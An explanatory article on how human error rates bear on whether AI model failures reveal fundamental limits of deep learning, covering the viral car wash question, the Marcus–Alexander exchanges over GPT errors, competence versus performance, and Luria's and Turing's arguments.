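# Human error baselines in judging whether AI limitations are fundamental

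## The dispute and the terms it uses

Human error baselines measure how often people fail at a task that an artificial intelligence (AI) system also fails at. They matter to a long-running dispute about deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Skeptics have often cited the mistakes of such systems as evidence of a ceiling, a level of ability that systems of a given design cannot pass, however much anyone scales or trains them. Their opponents reply that a model's failure cannot show it lacks an ability if people who have the ability fail in the same way. This can be called the human-error reply. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued the skeptics' position against the writer Scott Alexander, and shorter versions of their exchange tend to follow whenever a new mistake becomes famous.

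In February 2026 the mistake was about a car wash. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, trace it to a social media post about someone who wants to wash a car, lives 50 meters from a car wash, and asks whether to walk or drive. All four chat assistants in the post recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. Felix Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, repeated the question for Opper, a company whose software connects customers to many models. On a single try, 42 of the 53 models chose walking, giving the short distance and the fuel saved as reasons. Over ten tries each, five models chose driving every time and 33 never did.

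IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, by Euny Hong, divides the public reaction into two camps. Skeptics took the answers as confirmation that the systems are not intelligent. "Forget the Turing test if an LLM can't pass the car wash test," one of them wrote, referring to Alan Turing's proposal to judge whether machines can think by how they behave. Defenders blamed the people who had written an unclear question. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, wondered what anyone gains by leading a model into a wrong answer: "You can make a person do that." The objection Wunderlich met most often was that humans would fail the question too.

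Nobody had data on that, so the survey firm Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, who saw two buttons and no further context. Driving was the choice of 71.5 percent. Wunderlich had expected far more. Seven of the 53 models scored above 71.5 percent over their ten tries. The 28.5 percent of people who answered wrongly are a human baseline, which is the rate at which people fail the same task under stated conditions. That rate depends heavily on the conditions. When Li and colleagues asked trained volunteers to judge 100 similar everyday choices, the volunteers picked the right action in 96.5 percent of the ratings where a hidden requirement applied, though this figure is inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to select the items. Pay and recruitment also affect the results. The averages in *H-ARC* (2024), which measured how people do on a set of abstract reasoning puzzles,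 describe what a "paid Internet worker from Amazon Mechanical Turk will typically do" at the rate on offer. Stricter time limits or a bonus for correct answers might have changed those averages.

### How a language model produces an answer

The systems in the car wash test are large language models, which are neural networks trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one). To answer a question, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. The process repeats with the longer text until the answer is complete. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same model can answer the same question differently on different tries.

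Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. These steps affect the answer because each later token depends on them as well as on the question. Developers strengthen this behavior with reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards outputs that turn out well. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as the basis of modern reasoning models.

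Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, attributed the car wash failures mostly to small models and to models with this "thinking" switched off. That probably explains some of the failures. But Wunderlich's test required every model to fill in a field for its reasoning, and most still failed. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, one of Google's lightest models, chose driving in all ten runs.

### Competence and performance

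Whether any of this shows an inability depends on the distinction between performance and competence, which cognitive science took from the linguist Noam Chomsky. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines both terms so that they apply to machines. Performance is how closely a system's behavior on a task matches the standard for success, and competence is the system's capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who knows the material may freeze in an exam, while one who does not may do well by copying from a neighbor. A result alone therefore does not prove that an ability is present or missing.

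Both students have counterparts in the car wash test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote in its reasoning that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash anyway, but then chose walking. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, chose driving on its first try, on the grounds that walking burns calories and growing food pollutes. It gave the same argument in ten further tries but chose walking each time.

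Li and colleagues tested more systematically whether models answer correctly only because they favor one option. They paired each scenario with a near-identical one in which the hidden requirement no longer applies. For example, someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card, rather than to wash the car, can walk. A model that merely favors driving gets the original right and the altered version wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on the scenarios where the requirement applied, but it unnecessarily chose the more demanding option in 18 percent of trials. Human raters did so about 10 percent of the time.

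The exam nerves in the student example are an auxiliary factor, meaning something outside the ability under test that causes failure, such as unclear instructions or too little time. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models use the distinction almost entirely to discount successes, and rarely ask whether an auxiliary factor explains a failure. The complaint seems fair, but a determined defender can find some unfavorable condition behind any failure. Researchers can often test such an explanation by changing the suspected factor and leaving the rest of the task alone. If a student cannot solve a problem mentally but solves it at once with pen and paper, the student was short of working space. If the failure persists after every such change, the case for a hidden competence becomes weak.

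### Four kinds of failure

Confabulation means stating something false or invented as if it were known, without intending to deceive. For example, a man may sincerely say that he moved to a city for a job, even though the offer came months after the move. In models, people usually call confabulation hallucination. Motor1's *AutoZone Worker Claims Product Is Sold Out* retells one anecdote from a TikTok video, in which a worker at an American car-parts chain told a customer that the store did not carry a product. Minutes later the customer returned, insisting that AI had told him it did. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), all 30 models tested failed the same 362 questions, 4.2 percent of the set. One asked for the color of the label on a bottle of Delirium Tremens, a Belgian beer. Those wrong answers need not all be confabulations, since a model that offers a color as a guess has made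 an ordinary mistake.

A framing effect occurs when rewording a problem changes the answer even though the facts stay the same. For example, shoppers prefer ground beef labeled 80 percent lean to the same beef labeled 20 percent fat. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded the obstacle with numbers that invite calculation. The best of 12 models noticed the obstacle and declined to comply in 54.8 percent of cases. The researchers kept the items that made models fail, so this figure does not estimate everyday error. When a model had noticed the obstacle but complied anyway, they asked it about the relevant fact without the surrounding task. The model could often supply the fact, and they conclude that the fault lies in "elicitation, not competence." This fits the definition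 of a framing effect only loosely, because the follow-up removes the task as well as its wording.

The dispute concerns failures of out-of-distribution generalization, meaning poor performance on cases unlike those in a system's training or a person's experience. For example, a visitor from Chicago may look left before stepping off a curb in London, where the traffic comes from the right. Researchers have tested models with letter puzzles, in which the solver works out how one string of letters has changed and makes the corresponding change to another. Millière and Rathkopf recount how one research group found that models matched or beat the average person on these puzzles. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and inferred that they lack a general ability to reason by analogy. The first group replied that a scrambled alphabet forces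 the solver to count positions, which models did unreliably without a programming tool. Both sides accept that the scores dropped, but they disagree about whether counting is part of the ability to reason by analogy or an auxiliary factor.

Errors over long tasks are mistakes that become more likely as the number of steps grows, because each step can introduce an error and later steps build on earlier ones. A person adding up a long column of receipts by hand, for example, may misread one and carry the wrong total to the bottom. For models, the best-known example comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which used puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs and each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. Reasoning models of that time failed once the puzzles grew long enough. The programmer Simon Willison was unimpressed and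 considered the paper a more thorough example of the trick questions already in circulation. He also noted that the models ran out of output tokens, which limit how much text they can produce. Reaching that limit does not necessarily mean a model had lost track of the solution.

### Three meanings of "fundamental"

People who call a failure fundamental can mean at least three things by it, and the claims differ greatly in strength.

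The most modest claim is that scale alone will not fix the failure, meaning that it will persist with a larger network, more data and more computing power if the training recipe stays the same. Marcus discusses this claim with the physicist Brian Greene in World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*, which presents the "just scale it" hypothesis as one the field is quietly abandoning. Someone can accept this claim and still expect a new training method or a different kind of network to solve the problem.

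A stronger claim is that nothing within deep learning will fix the failure, so progress needs a different sort of system, or at least a large component of one. The strongest claim is that no machine could ever overcome it. The philosopher John Searle is often cited here, but his argument is a poor fit for disputes about errors. As van Duijn and colleagues summarize it, no amount of successful behavior would settle whether a machine thinks. If that is right, the doubt would remain even if a machine answered every question correctly, so a wrong answer about a car wash does not add to it.

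The limits of direct answers show how much the modest claim can differ from the stronger one. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work proving that the transformer, the standard type of language model, cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass through the network. This limit comes from the design, so if any limit is fundamental, this one is. Yet when the same network writes out intermediate steps, each step adds to what it can compute, and it can solve problems that it could not solve in one pass. This remedy changes how the network is used and stays entirely within deep learning.

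Many disputes shift between these meanings without anyone noticing. For example, a skeptic shows that larger models still make some mistake and concludes that deep learning is a dead end, though the evidence supports only the claim about scale. An opponent produces a reasoning model that gets the question right and declares the skeptic refuted. But the reasoning model owes its success partly to a new kind of training, so it doesn't refute a skeptic who doubted only scale. To judge the evidence, a reader has to ask whether the claim would be refuted by the success of a larger model trained the same way, of any deep learning system, or of any machine.

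### What an error shows and whether to rely on the system

All of this concerns what an error shows about future ability. What the error means for someone who relies on a system today is a separate question, and evidence that matters a great deal to one question can be almost irrelevant to the other.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) assembled 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped them into families of four close variants, and ran each question repeatedly on 18 models. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Given four tries at each variant, or sixteen tries per family, these models got at least one right in every family, but their chance of getting all sixteen right averaged only 85.8 percent. The researchers call the best-of-several score a "capability ceiling," meaning the most that a model achieves now,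 not a ceiling in the skeptics' sense. If anything, the results count against the skeptics' kind of ceiling, since the best models could solve something in every family. The lower figure is more relevant to a business that needs the right answer every time.

The human baseline also matters in different ways in the two cases. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose driving in seven of Wunderlich's ten tries, almost exactly the rate among the 10,000 people. Anyone who infers a permanent inability from the three failures has to explain why the same inference does not apply to the people who gave the wrong answer. A company that uses the model to answer customers will send out wrong answers, and the online crowd's error rate matters to the company mainly if it would otherwise hire those people.

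## The case that model errors reveal a limit of the method

A single wrong answer proves very little, and the more careful skeptics do not rest their case on one. Marcus and his regular co-author Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, followed OpenAI's GPT models from one generation to the next and argued from the pattern of their mistakes. Their argument has three premises:

1. Each generation of models makes the same kinds of error as the last, even where particular mistakes have disappeared.
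2. These errors have a common cause in how the systems work. A language model learns which words tend to go together, and this does not give it a model of the world that the words describe.
3. More data and larger networks make the errors less frequent but leave that cause in place.

If all three are true, a language model will stay unreliable however large it gets, and its mistakes result from a limit of the method. Marcus applies this conclusion to language models on their own, but not to hybrids that combine them with symbolic systems, which are programs that work with explicit facts and rules. So he claims that deep learning needs a large extra component, but leaves open that some machine could do better.

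None of the three premises refers to people, but Alexander's summary of the argument does. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, he takes Marcus to reason that GPT makes ridiculous mistakes "that no human would make" and must therefore lack the ability to model the world. The human-error reply directly challenges that version. The three premises are harder to attack because they rely on what causes the errors and how long they last.

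### The errors in GPT-2 and GPT-3

Marcus published his first list of model errors in January 2020, in an article in The Gradient titled *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, and continued passages that users started. When a prompt described two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. For four plates with one cookie each, it gave a total of 24 cookies. It completed a prompt about someone who grew up in Athens with fluent Greek, but gave fluent Creole for someone who grew up in Mykonos. In three runs of a prompt about a man from Delphi, it gave his likely language as Greek, Latin and Coptic Arabic.

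Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of an idea that philosophers associate with John Locke, that experience can produce a mind with hardly anything built in. The model had no built-in grammar or notion of objects, space or time, but it had an enormous amount of text. Marcus thought that if it still could not keep track of three trophies, it was time to invest in different approaches. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had told The New Yorker that perfect prediction of the next word would be equivalent to understanding. Marcus replied that people constantly understand words they did not predict. His reply shows that people can understand without predicting, but it leaves open whether a machine could predict perfectly without understanding, which is the possibility Sutskever had ruled out.

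GPT-3 followed later that year with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, reported that it had the same weaknesses. In one prompt, someone absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, cannot smell it because of a cold, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table was too wide for a doorway, and the model suggested sawing the door in half. In a third, a lawyer's trousers were stained, and the model had the lawyer go to court in a bathing suit.

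Marcus and Davis illustrate the second premise most clearly with the juice example. The prompt reads like the start of a poisoning story. They argued that GPT-3's continuation had the drinker die because similar phrases often come before a death in its training text. A system that drew inferences about the drink would have considered whether the two juices are dangerous together.

Marcus and Davis expected defenders to reword the question, and they tried it themselves. With a longer introduction and two options to choose from, GPT-3 correctly answered that the mixture was safe. An optimist would conclude that the model had the knowledge all along and that the first wording had failed to elicit it. Marcus and Davis answered that nobody can tell in advance which wording will work. This is a good reason not to trust GPT-3 with advice about drinks, but it is weaker evidence about the model's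 ability, because a clearer question should not help a model with no knowledge of juice. However, one correct choice between two options could easily be luck.

### Marcus on why human error is no excuse

Marcus, in *Humans versus Machines*, accepts that people say false things because they lie, misremember, fail to think a statement through, take drugs or suffer from mental disorders. None of these causes applies to a language model, so he holds that its errors must come from a different process even when they look human. He argues that the model errs because it does not distinguish truth from falsehood, has no reasoning process that guarantees correct inferences, and cannot check its work against the facts. Because it produces both true and false statements by reconstructing which words are likely in a context, he expects some errors even after training on perfect data.

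The third cause has held up least well. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, argues in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* (2025) that reasoning models do much better on many tasks because they can double-check their work. No person meets the standard implied by the second cause either. The first is the hardest to assess because a list of wrong answers isn't enough to determine what happens inside the model.

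Marcus also makes an argument that does not depend on where errors come from. People want artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with broad, human-level ability, to reason and plan reliably across many subjects. Its purpose is not to recreate humans, and nobody wants it to lie or have psychiatric disorders. Marcus points out that human mistakes do not fix the limitations of machines.

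Gary Marcus wrote a book about human error, so he is unlikely to have overlooked how often people err. *Kluge* (2008) describes flaws of the human mind, including unreliable memory and choices that change with the wording of a problem. A kluge is a clumsy solution that works surprisingly well, and Marcus argues that evolution built the mind out of them. *Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection*, a review of the book, argues that he holds minds and language models to the same impossible standard. In the book he compares human memory with "postal-code memory," in which a computer stores each item at an address and retrieves it exactly.

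The reviewer objects that this ignores trade-offs. A network that only memorizes its training data is useless on new cases. In a 1993 experiment by Jeffrey Elman, a network with an extensive memory failed to learn the core relationships of a grammar. When Elman made the network forget everything after a few words, it learned the basic rules. Some forgetting, and perhaps some invention, may therefore be unavoidable in learning. Marcus partly agrees, writing that the process by which models generalize also creates their hallucinations. But he believes a different process could avoid the problem, and he described one in a 2001 book.

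His argument about goals seems right as advice to anyone who buys or builds these systems. But it cannot establish a limit on what the method can achieve, because a machine that falls short of a standard today may still be able to reach it later.

### Seven differences between human and model judgment

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) gives the most detailed recent defense of the second premise. It divides human judgment into seven stages and compares each with the operation that takes its place in a language model. At every stage it identifies a "fault line," a point where the two processes differ in kind even if their results look alike.

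| Fault line | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social contact | Start from text |
| Parsing | Take in a situation with objects, people and intentions | Cut a string of characters into tokens |
| Experience | Draw on remembered events and an intuitive grasp of physics and psychology | Draw on statistical associations between words |
| Motivation | Have emotions and goals that direct their thinking | Have no aims of their own |
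| Causality | Reason about causes and about what would have happened otherwise | Rely on correlations in text |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can withhold judgment | Have no monitor of uncertainty and must produce an output |
| Value | Make judgments that express who they are and have consequences for them | Predict likely words, with nothing at stake |

Several of the differences between humans and models are linked to typical errors. A model that reads only a transcript may take the threat "say that again and see what happens" as a neutral remark. The software that cuts text into tokens may split "therapist" into "the rapist." Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite experiments in which models did much worse on unfamiliar or hypothetical causal relationships. They acknowledge that some models now accept images and sound, but regard this as a poor substitute for exploring the world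 with a body.

They make their boldest claim about metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking: "LLMs lack metacognition entirely." A person who feels unsure can look something up or decline to answer. On their account, a large language model that writes "I'm not sure" is producing a likely phrase with no internal measure of confidence behind it. Nothing in the model separates a true continuation from a false one, they conclude, so confabulation is a normal result of the design. If this is correct, it supports Marcus's claims that models cannot tell truth from falsehood and that they cannot check their work.

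The article is a Perspective, a type of journal piece that argues for a view, and it contains no experiment on metacognition. Part of its claim is also hasty, because a model that must produce some output can still decline to answer by saying "I don't know". The more important question is whether those words, or the probabilities the network computes, track its chances of being right. Researchers can test this by comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy on new questions. If a model is consistently more confident when it is right, it has some internal signal of its own reliability.

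Getting a usable signal of uncertainty from a large network is still difficult. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, contrasts AI's answers with weather forecasts, which come with probabilities. He describes a new method by Peter Coveney and Wouter Edeling that estimates how uncertainty about the strength of a network's connections affects some of its predictions. Nobody has yet shown that the method can detect a chatbot's hallucinations.

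Even if all seven differences are real, they do not obviously imply a ceiling. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that more data and parameters refine a "function approximator," a system that fits a mathematical function to examples, without changing the underlying computation. Marcus describes neural networks the same way in an interview with Communications of the ACM. But a computation can stay the same in kind while its results keep improving. Quattrociocchi and colleagues seem to allow for this. Their main worry is a condition they call Epistemia, in which plausible wording takes the place of evaluating a claim, and they say it persists even when a system's answers are accurate. Epistemia may be a good reason to worry about how people use such systems, but it does not limit how accurate their answers can become, because it can occur even when those answers are accurate.

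### What happened to the listed errors

In June 2022 Alexander tried Marcus's old prompts on an advanced version of GPT-3. He reports in *My Bet* that it got between five and seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed right, depending on how strictly one grades. Of six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, it got four clearly right, and he gave it half credit for a fifth. For each prompt, he also tried a similar example of his own, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's questions by hand. He concluded that each deficiency Marcus pointed out tended to disappear within a year or two, when the next model arrived.

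Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, agreeing that any given question was now more likely to get a correct answer. But he and Davis had described six categories of failure: biological reasoning, physical reasoning, social reasoning, practical reasoning, keeping track of objects and individuals, and non sequiturs. He asked whether anyone would seriously claim that a model had solved one of them. He saw improvement but "zero qualitative change." He acknowledged that OpenAI had never given him and Davis proper access, and that about 150 trials through a stranger's account could support only "a pretty good hunch."

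Davis also found a flaw in Alexander's method. Alexander retested only prompts that the older model got wrong, so he could detect improvement but not backsliding, where a newer model fails a question that an older one got right. Chance makes the problem worse, because a model's answers vary from run to run and some old failures will come out right on a second try even if the model hasn't changed.

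Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, reran the whole set of tests. The 2020 version of GPT-3 had succeeded in 71 of 157 tests, or 45 percent, and the 2022 version succeeded in 40 of 80, or 50 percent. The newer version gave fewer bizarre answers, but it also failed some tests that the older one had passed. For example, when six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, the older version correctly counted seven frogs, while the newer one counted five.

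Testing the full set was clearly better than testing six old failures, but with so few questions, the result is compatible with anything from a small decline to a substantial improvement. The result also depended on grading. Alexander gave his model half credit for answering that the bathing suit was inappropriate for court but that the lawyer might be able to explain. Davis and Marcus failed an answer with an almost identical opening because it added that a court might allow the outfit in very hot weather.

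GPT-4 largely ended the argument over these particular questions. A 2023 forum post, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, reports that GPT-4 answered all 15 prompts from Alexander's essay correctly. Some commenters suspected that OpenAI had trained the model on the questions, which were famous by then. One of them reworded a couple and found that GPT-4 did just as well.

Todd summed up this record in February 2025. By his count, GPT-3 could answer most of the GPT-2 list two years after Marcus published it, and GPT-4 could answer most of the remaining problems a year after that. He relied on other people's retests for both. For his own test, he used newer questions that Marcus had put to GPT-4o, the free version of ChatGPT, which had left several states out of a table of US states. Todd gave the same request to o1, a reasoning model that cost $20 a month, and it listed all 50. It could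 also add a column for population density and count the vowels in each name. He assumed that the table still contained some errors, as he would with a human assistant's work.

For the listed errors, these results are strong evidence against the first premise. They bear less on the third, because the models differ in more than size. Marcus noted that the GPT-3 of 2022 had already had some reinforcement learning, and o1 had much more. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argued that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. He was also suspicious of step-by-step reasoning from the start. In 2022 Davis asked GPT-3 when Sally's dead cow would be alive again, adding the then-fashionable prompt "Let's think step by step," and the model concluded that it would take nine months. Three years later, in *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of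 the ACM, Marcus described reasoning models as attempts to "rescue the inherent limitations" of language models. He may be right that scale alone was not enough, but reasoning models succeeded on his own questions, and they were developed within deep learning.

No one appears to have published a rerun of the 2020 lists on the models of late 2026, and the questions are now too well known to be a good test. The closest evidence is the near-perfect single-try scores of the best models on the easy questions that Kelly and colleagues assembled. Mistakes of the old type still occur, as on the car wash question, which calls for the same sort of practical reasoning as the dining table question.

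In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published in November, Marcus (2026) still holds that language models are unreliable and poor at following instructions. He mainly cites studies in which companies got little return on their spending. Returns depend on prices and on how companies use the tools as well as on errors, so these studies are weak evidence of a limit of the method.

### Testing whether the general problem remains

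Skeptics answer this record by saying that the examples get fixed while the general problem remains. That can happen, and Alexander himself gives the example of ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that worked mostly by matching keywords. If a user said "hello" in the middle of an hour-long conversation, ELIZA would try to start a new one. Its makers could easily have fixed this in an ELIZA 2.0, but that version would still have had nothing like human intelligence.

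Critics can give the same answer after every improvement, so they need to name a result that would count against it. The bet that Marcus offered Alexander in 2022 does not provide one. Marcus proposed that, with unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis could find "lots of examples" of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. He allowed that breaking the model might take three paragraphs instead of one. But a determined person can find many failures even in a system that is right 99 percent of the time. Davis's complaint about Alexander applies here in reverse, since someone who looks only for new failures cannot detect improvement.

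The categories also need to stay fixed. Marcus and Davis's 2020 article had a heading for psychological reasoning, but Marcus's 2022 list had practical reasoning in its place.

One commenter on the GPT-4 post suggested a better test. If some class of problems will stay hard for language models, someone should be able to build a benchmark that models keep failing year after year. For a fair test, the skeptic would have to describe each class in advance, precisely enough for other people to write questions for it. The testers would give each new model fresh questions that had been kept secret, run every question several times, and grade the answers by rules published in advance. They would also give the questions to people, to check that the questions measure something people can do. The skeptic would also have to name an error rate at which he would give up the claim.

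If models did well on the published questions but kept failing fresh ones of the same class, Marcus would be right that developers had fixed only the examples. If errors on the fresh questions fell just as quickly, the general problem would be shrinking too. Testing the third premise would also require comparing small and large models with the same training recipe, to separate the effect of scale from that of new methods. So far, people have run only small tests with fresh questions, such as Alexander's matching examples and the reworded prompts for GPT-4. Both went against Marcus, but they covered only a handful of questions.

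## The reply that people make the same errors

The human-error reply is much older than deep learning. Turing used an early version in 1950 against opponents who cited a mathematical proof that every computer has limits, which is a stronger argument than a list of wrong answers.

### Turing and the mathematical objection

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) describes what he calls the mathematical objection, the argument that mathematical results prove machines have a disability the human mind does not share. The logician Kurt Gödel had shown that any consistent and sufficiently powerful logical system contains statements that cannot be proved or disproved within it. Turing had a similar result about digital computers. Suppose someone describes a second machine to a computer that answers yes-or-no questions, and asks whether the second machine will ever answer "Yes" to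 anything. If the second machine bears a certain relation to the first, the computer will either answer wrongly or never answer, however much time and memory it has.

Turing's short answer was that critics had claimed "without any sort of proof" that the human mind is free of the limits that apply to machines. He did not think this settled the matter. He accepted that we genuinely feel superior when a machine gives an answer we know must be wrong, but he thought people give wrong answers too often themselves to be very pleased about it. He added that catching one machine in an error is a victory over that machine only, and another may get the question right.

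This answer shows that the objectors had proved only half of what they needed, not that people have the same limit. It is a good reply to anyone who claims a proof, but it is less effective against someone who claims only to have evidence.

Turing also responded to a looser objection, closer to the modern dispute, that no machine would ever use words properly, learn from experience or do anything really new. He thought people who said this were generalizing from the machines they had seen, most of which could store very little. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

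### Readers on autopilot

In February 2019 OpenAI published selected samples of GPT-2's writing. Sarah Constantin (2019), in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, reports that they looked completely normal when she skimmed them but stopped making sense when she read them carefully. In one, a scientist names some unicorns after their distinctive horn, and in the next sentence they have four horns. In another, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. A few of her acquaintances could find nothing odd in the samples even when asked to look for flaws.

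Constantin connected this with an idea from Robin Hanson, a professor who had marked student essays for 18 years. Hanson thought the median student mostly learns which words tend to go together, and gives the wrong answer when a question requires more than that. Marcus and Davis later described GPT-3 in almost the same terms.

Constantin's evidence supports less than later defenders of language models might want. Missing an absurdity while skimming is a different mistake from writing one, as GPT-2 did. One commenter objected that human writing is rarely so incoherent, even online. Constantin also believed that concentration makes a real difference. Marcus could have agreed with all of this, and with her view that machine learning could do effortless pattern recognition but that explicit reasoning was generally beyond it at the time.

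### Alexander's evidence

Alexander cited Constantin's essay in June 2022, in his main reply to Marcus on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and went further than she had. Marcus held that GPT-3 lacked a model of the world. Alexander answered that people have such models only loosely, as messy habits of thought that approximate logic when they work well. He offered five kinds of evidence:

- He asked a five-year-old the questions that Marcus had asked GPT. She got 73 percent right, against 63 percent for GPT-3.
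- He once dreamed that his bride missed the wedding and that he married a friend so as not to disappoint the guests. This made perfect sense to him in the dream, and he predicted that sleeping people would do poorly on Marcus's questions.
- An anonymous post on the forum 4chan, by someone who claimed to have tested prisoners, asserted that most people with an IQ below 90 cannot say how they would have felt if they had skipped breakfast.
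- In the Linda problem, people read a description of a woman who sounds like a feminist. Many then judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.
- The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria put simple logic problems to Uzbek peasants, who gave answers that a schoolchild would get marked wrong.

Alexander concluded that the brain starts by predicting simple patterns and adds layers of abstraction to predict them better, until some of the layers work like formal logic. A world model would then be a late product of pattern-matching instead of a separate faculty. He noted that when one part of the brain dies, another can usually take over its work, so the regions may not differ much in basic design. He also thought that the five million years or so between chimpanzees and humans gave evolution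 enough time to enlarge the brain but too little to produce a new kind. If he was right, a bigger network with more data might develop a world model without anyone building one in. He put his confidence at "close to 50-50" and thought Marcus was wrong to treat the question as closed.

Most of this evidence is thin. The test involved only one five-year-old. If she answered the 15 prompts Alexander had used before, the scores correspond to 11 and 9.5 correct answers, a gap that could easily be chance. The questions also favored her, because Marcus had published them as examples of what earlier GPT models got wrong. A five-year-old clearly has some model of the world, since she can find her way around a house and knows what happens to a dropped cup. Her score therefore shows that someone can have a world model and still do badly on these questions, but not that GPT-3 had one.

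The dream experiment remained a prediction, although Alexander pointed out that other researchers have questioned people while they dream. The 4chan post should count for nothing. Alexander admitted he had no proof of who wrote it, but said it fit some of his experience giving cognitive exams to patients. The Linda problem is much stronger evidence, because psychologists have studied it for decades.

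In February 2026 Alexander added a better argument, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain also learns largely by predicting its next sensory inputs. Yet a person doing arithmetic is not thinking about predictions, and Alexander argues that the same may be true of a model. He cites work at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude represents quantities such as the current line's character count as curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. Training on prediction had therefore produced a way of counting, which is evidence against the idea that language models learn only which words go together, but it doesn't show that a model knows two fruit juices are safe to mix.

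### What Luria's interviews show

In *The Making of Mind*, Luria explains that he wanted to learn how social change alters thinking. In the early 1930s he went to hamlets and nomad camps in Uzbekistan and Kirghizia, where the Soviet state was collectivizing farms. He told one peasant that all bears are white where there is always snow and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya, then asked what color the bears there are. The peasant replied that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about things he had not seen. In another conversation, Luria said that there are no camels in Germany and asked whether a particular German city had camels. The answer was that a large city should have camels.

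Alexander took these answers to show that people acquire logical reasoning from a culture with a tradition of abstract thought. In his foreword to Luria's book on the expeditions, the psychologist Michael Cole (1976) recounts that critics in Moscow thought the findings could be read as an insult to the peasants, even though Luria had emphasized the benefits of collectivization and how quickly people learned new ways of thinking. If the peasants did learn quickly, their earlier answers didn't show a fixed limit on their reasoning. This is probably the most useful point in the interviews for Alexander's side.

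But the peasants may have been reasoning logically. The one asked about bears argued that he spoke only of what he had seen, and he had seen only black bears, so he would not say anything about the bears there. He was declining to accept a stranger's premise, and he even explained that the word of a man of 60 or 80 who had seen a white bear would change his mind. *Does The Hedgehog Climb Trees* (1998) distinguishes a "theoretical" way of reasoning, which takes the premises as given, from an "empirical" way, which relies on what the reasoner knows, and holds that people use both. In one example, everyone who owns a house pays house tax, Boima does not pay it, and the question is whether he owns a house. Someone who reasons theoretically says no, while someone who reasons empirically may want to know more about Boima.

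An American group led by Cole and Sylvia Scribner repeated the syllogism studies in other parts of the world and got similar results. People without schooling generally solved the problems only when the conclusion fit facts they already knew. Scholars still disagree about why. Followers of Jean Piaget, who studied how children's thinking develops, believe that logical deduction had not developed in these adults. Cole and Scribner at first accepted this explanation but later withdrew their support. Luria's questions about similarity are equally open to interpretation. When he asked what a chicken and a dog have in common, a peasant listed differences, but agreed that the word "animal" fit both once Luria suggested it. According to Language Log's *One question, two answers, three interpretations*, Richard Nisbett and James Flynn, whom Alexander relied on, took ideas from this research for books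 on how people in different times and places judge similarity.

The refusal reading does not fit every answer. The peasant who expected camels in a German city accepted the question and answered from general knowledge, even after Luria repeated the premise. But where the reading does fit, it weakens Alexander's use of the interviews, because people who decline a test provide little evidence about whether logic develops from pattern-matching. They are also a poor comparison for GPT-3, which was not declining a question when it wrote that the juice drinker was dead.

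### Buckner on inflated pictures of human ability

Many unfair comparisons judge non-humans against an exaggerated picture of human ability, a bias that the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors* (2021). He first used the word for research on animals. In some studies, human participants sat on a familiar caregiver's lap while chimpanzees faced strangers through Plexiglas, and skeptics overlooked the difference. Buckner argues that critics of deep learning make the same kind of mistake in four common complaints.

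The first criticism is that networks need far too much data. ImageNet, a standard collection for training networks to label pictures, has 14 million images. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, learned from more than 100 million games against itself, while Lee cannot have played more than 50,000. People seem to learn a new object or written character from a single example.

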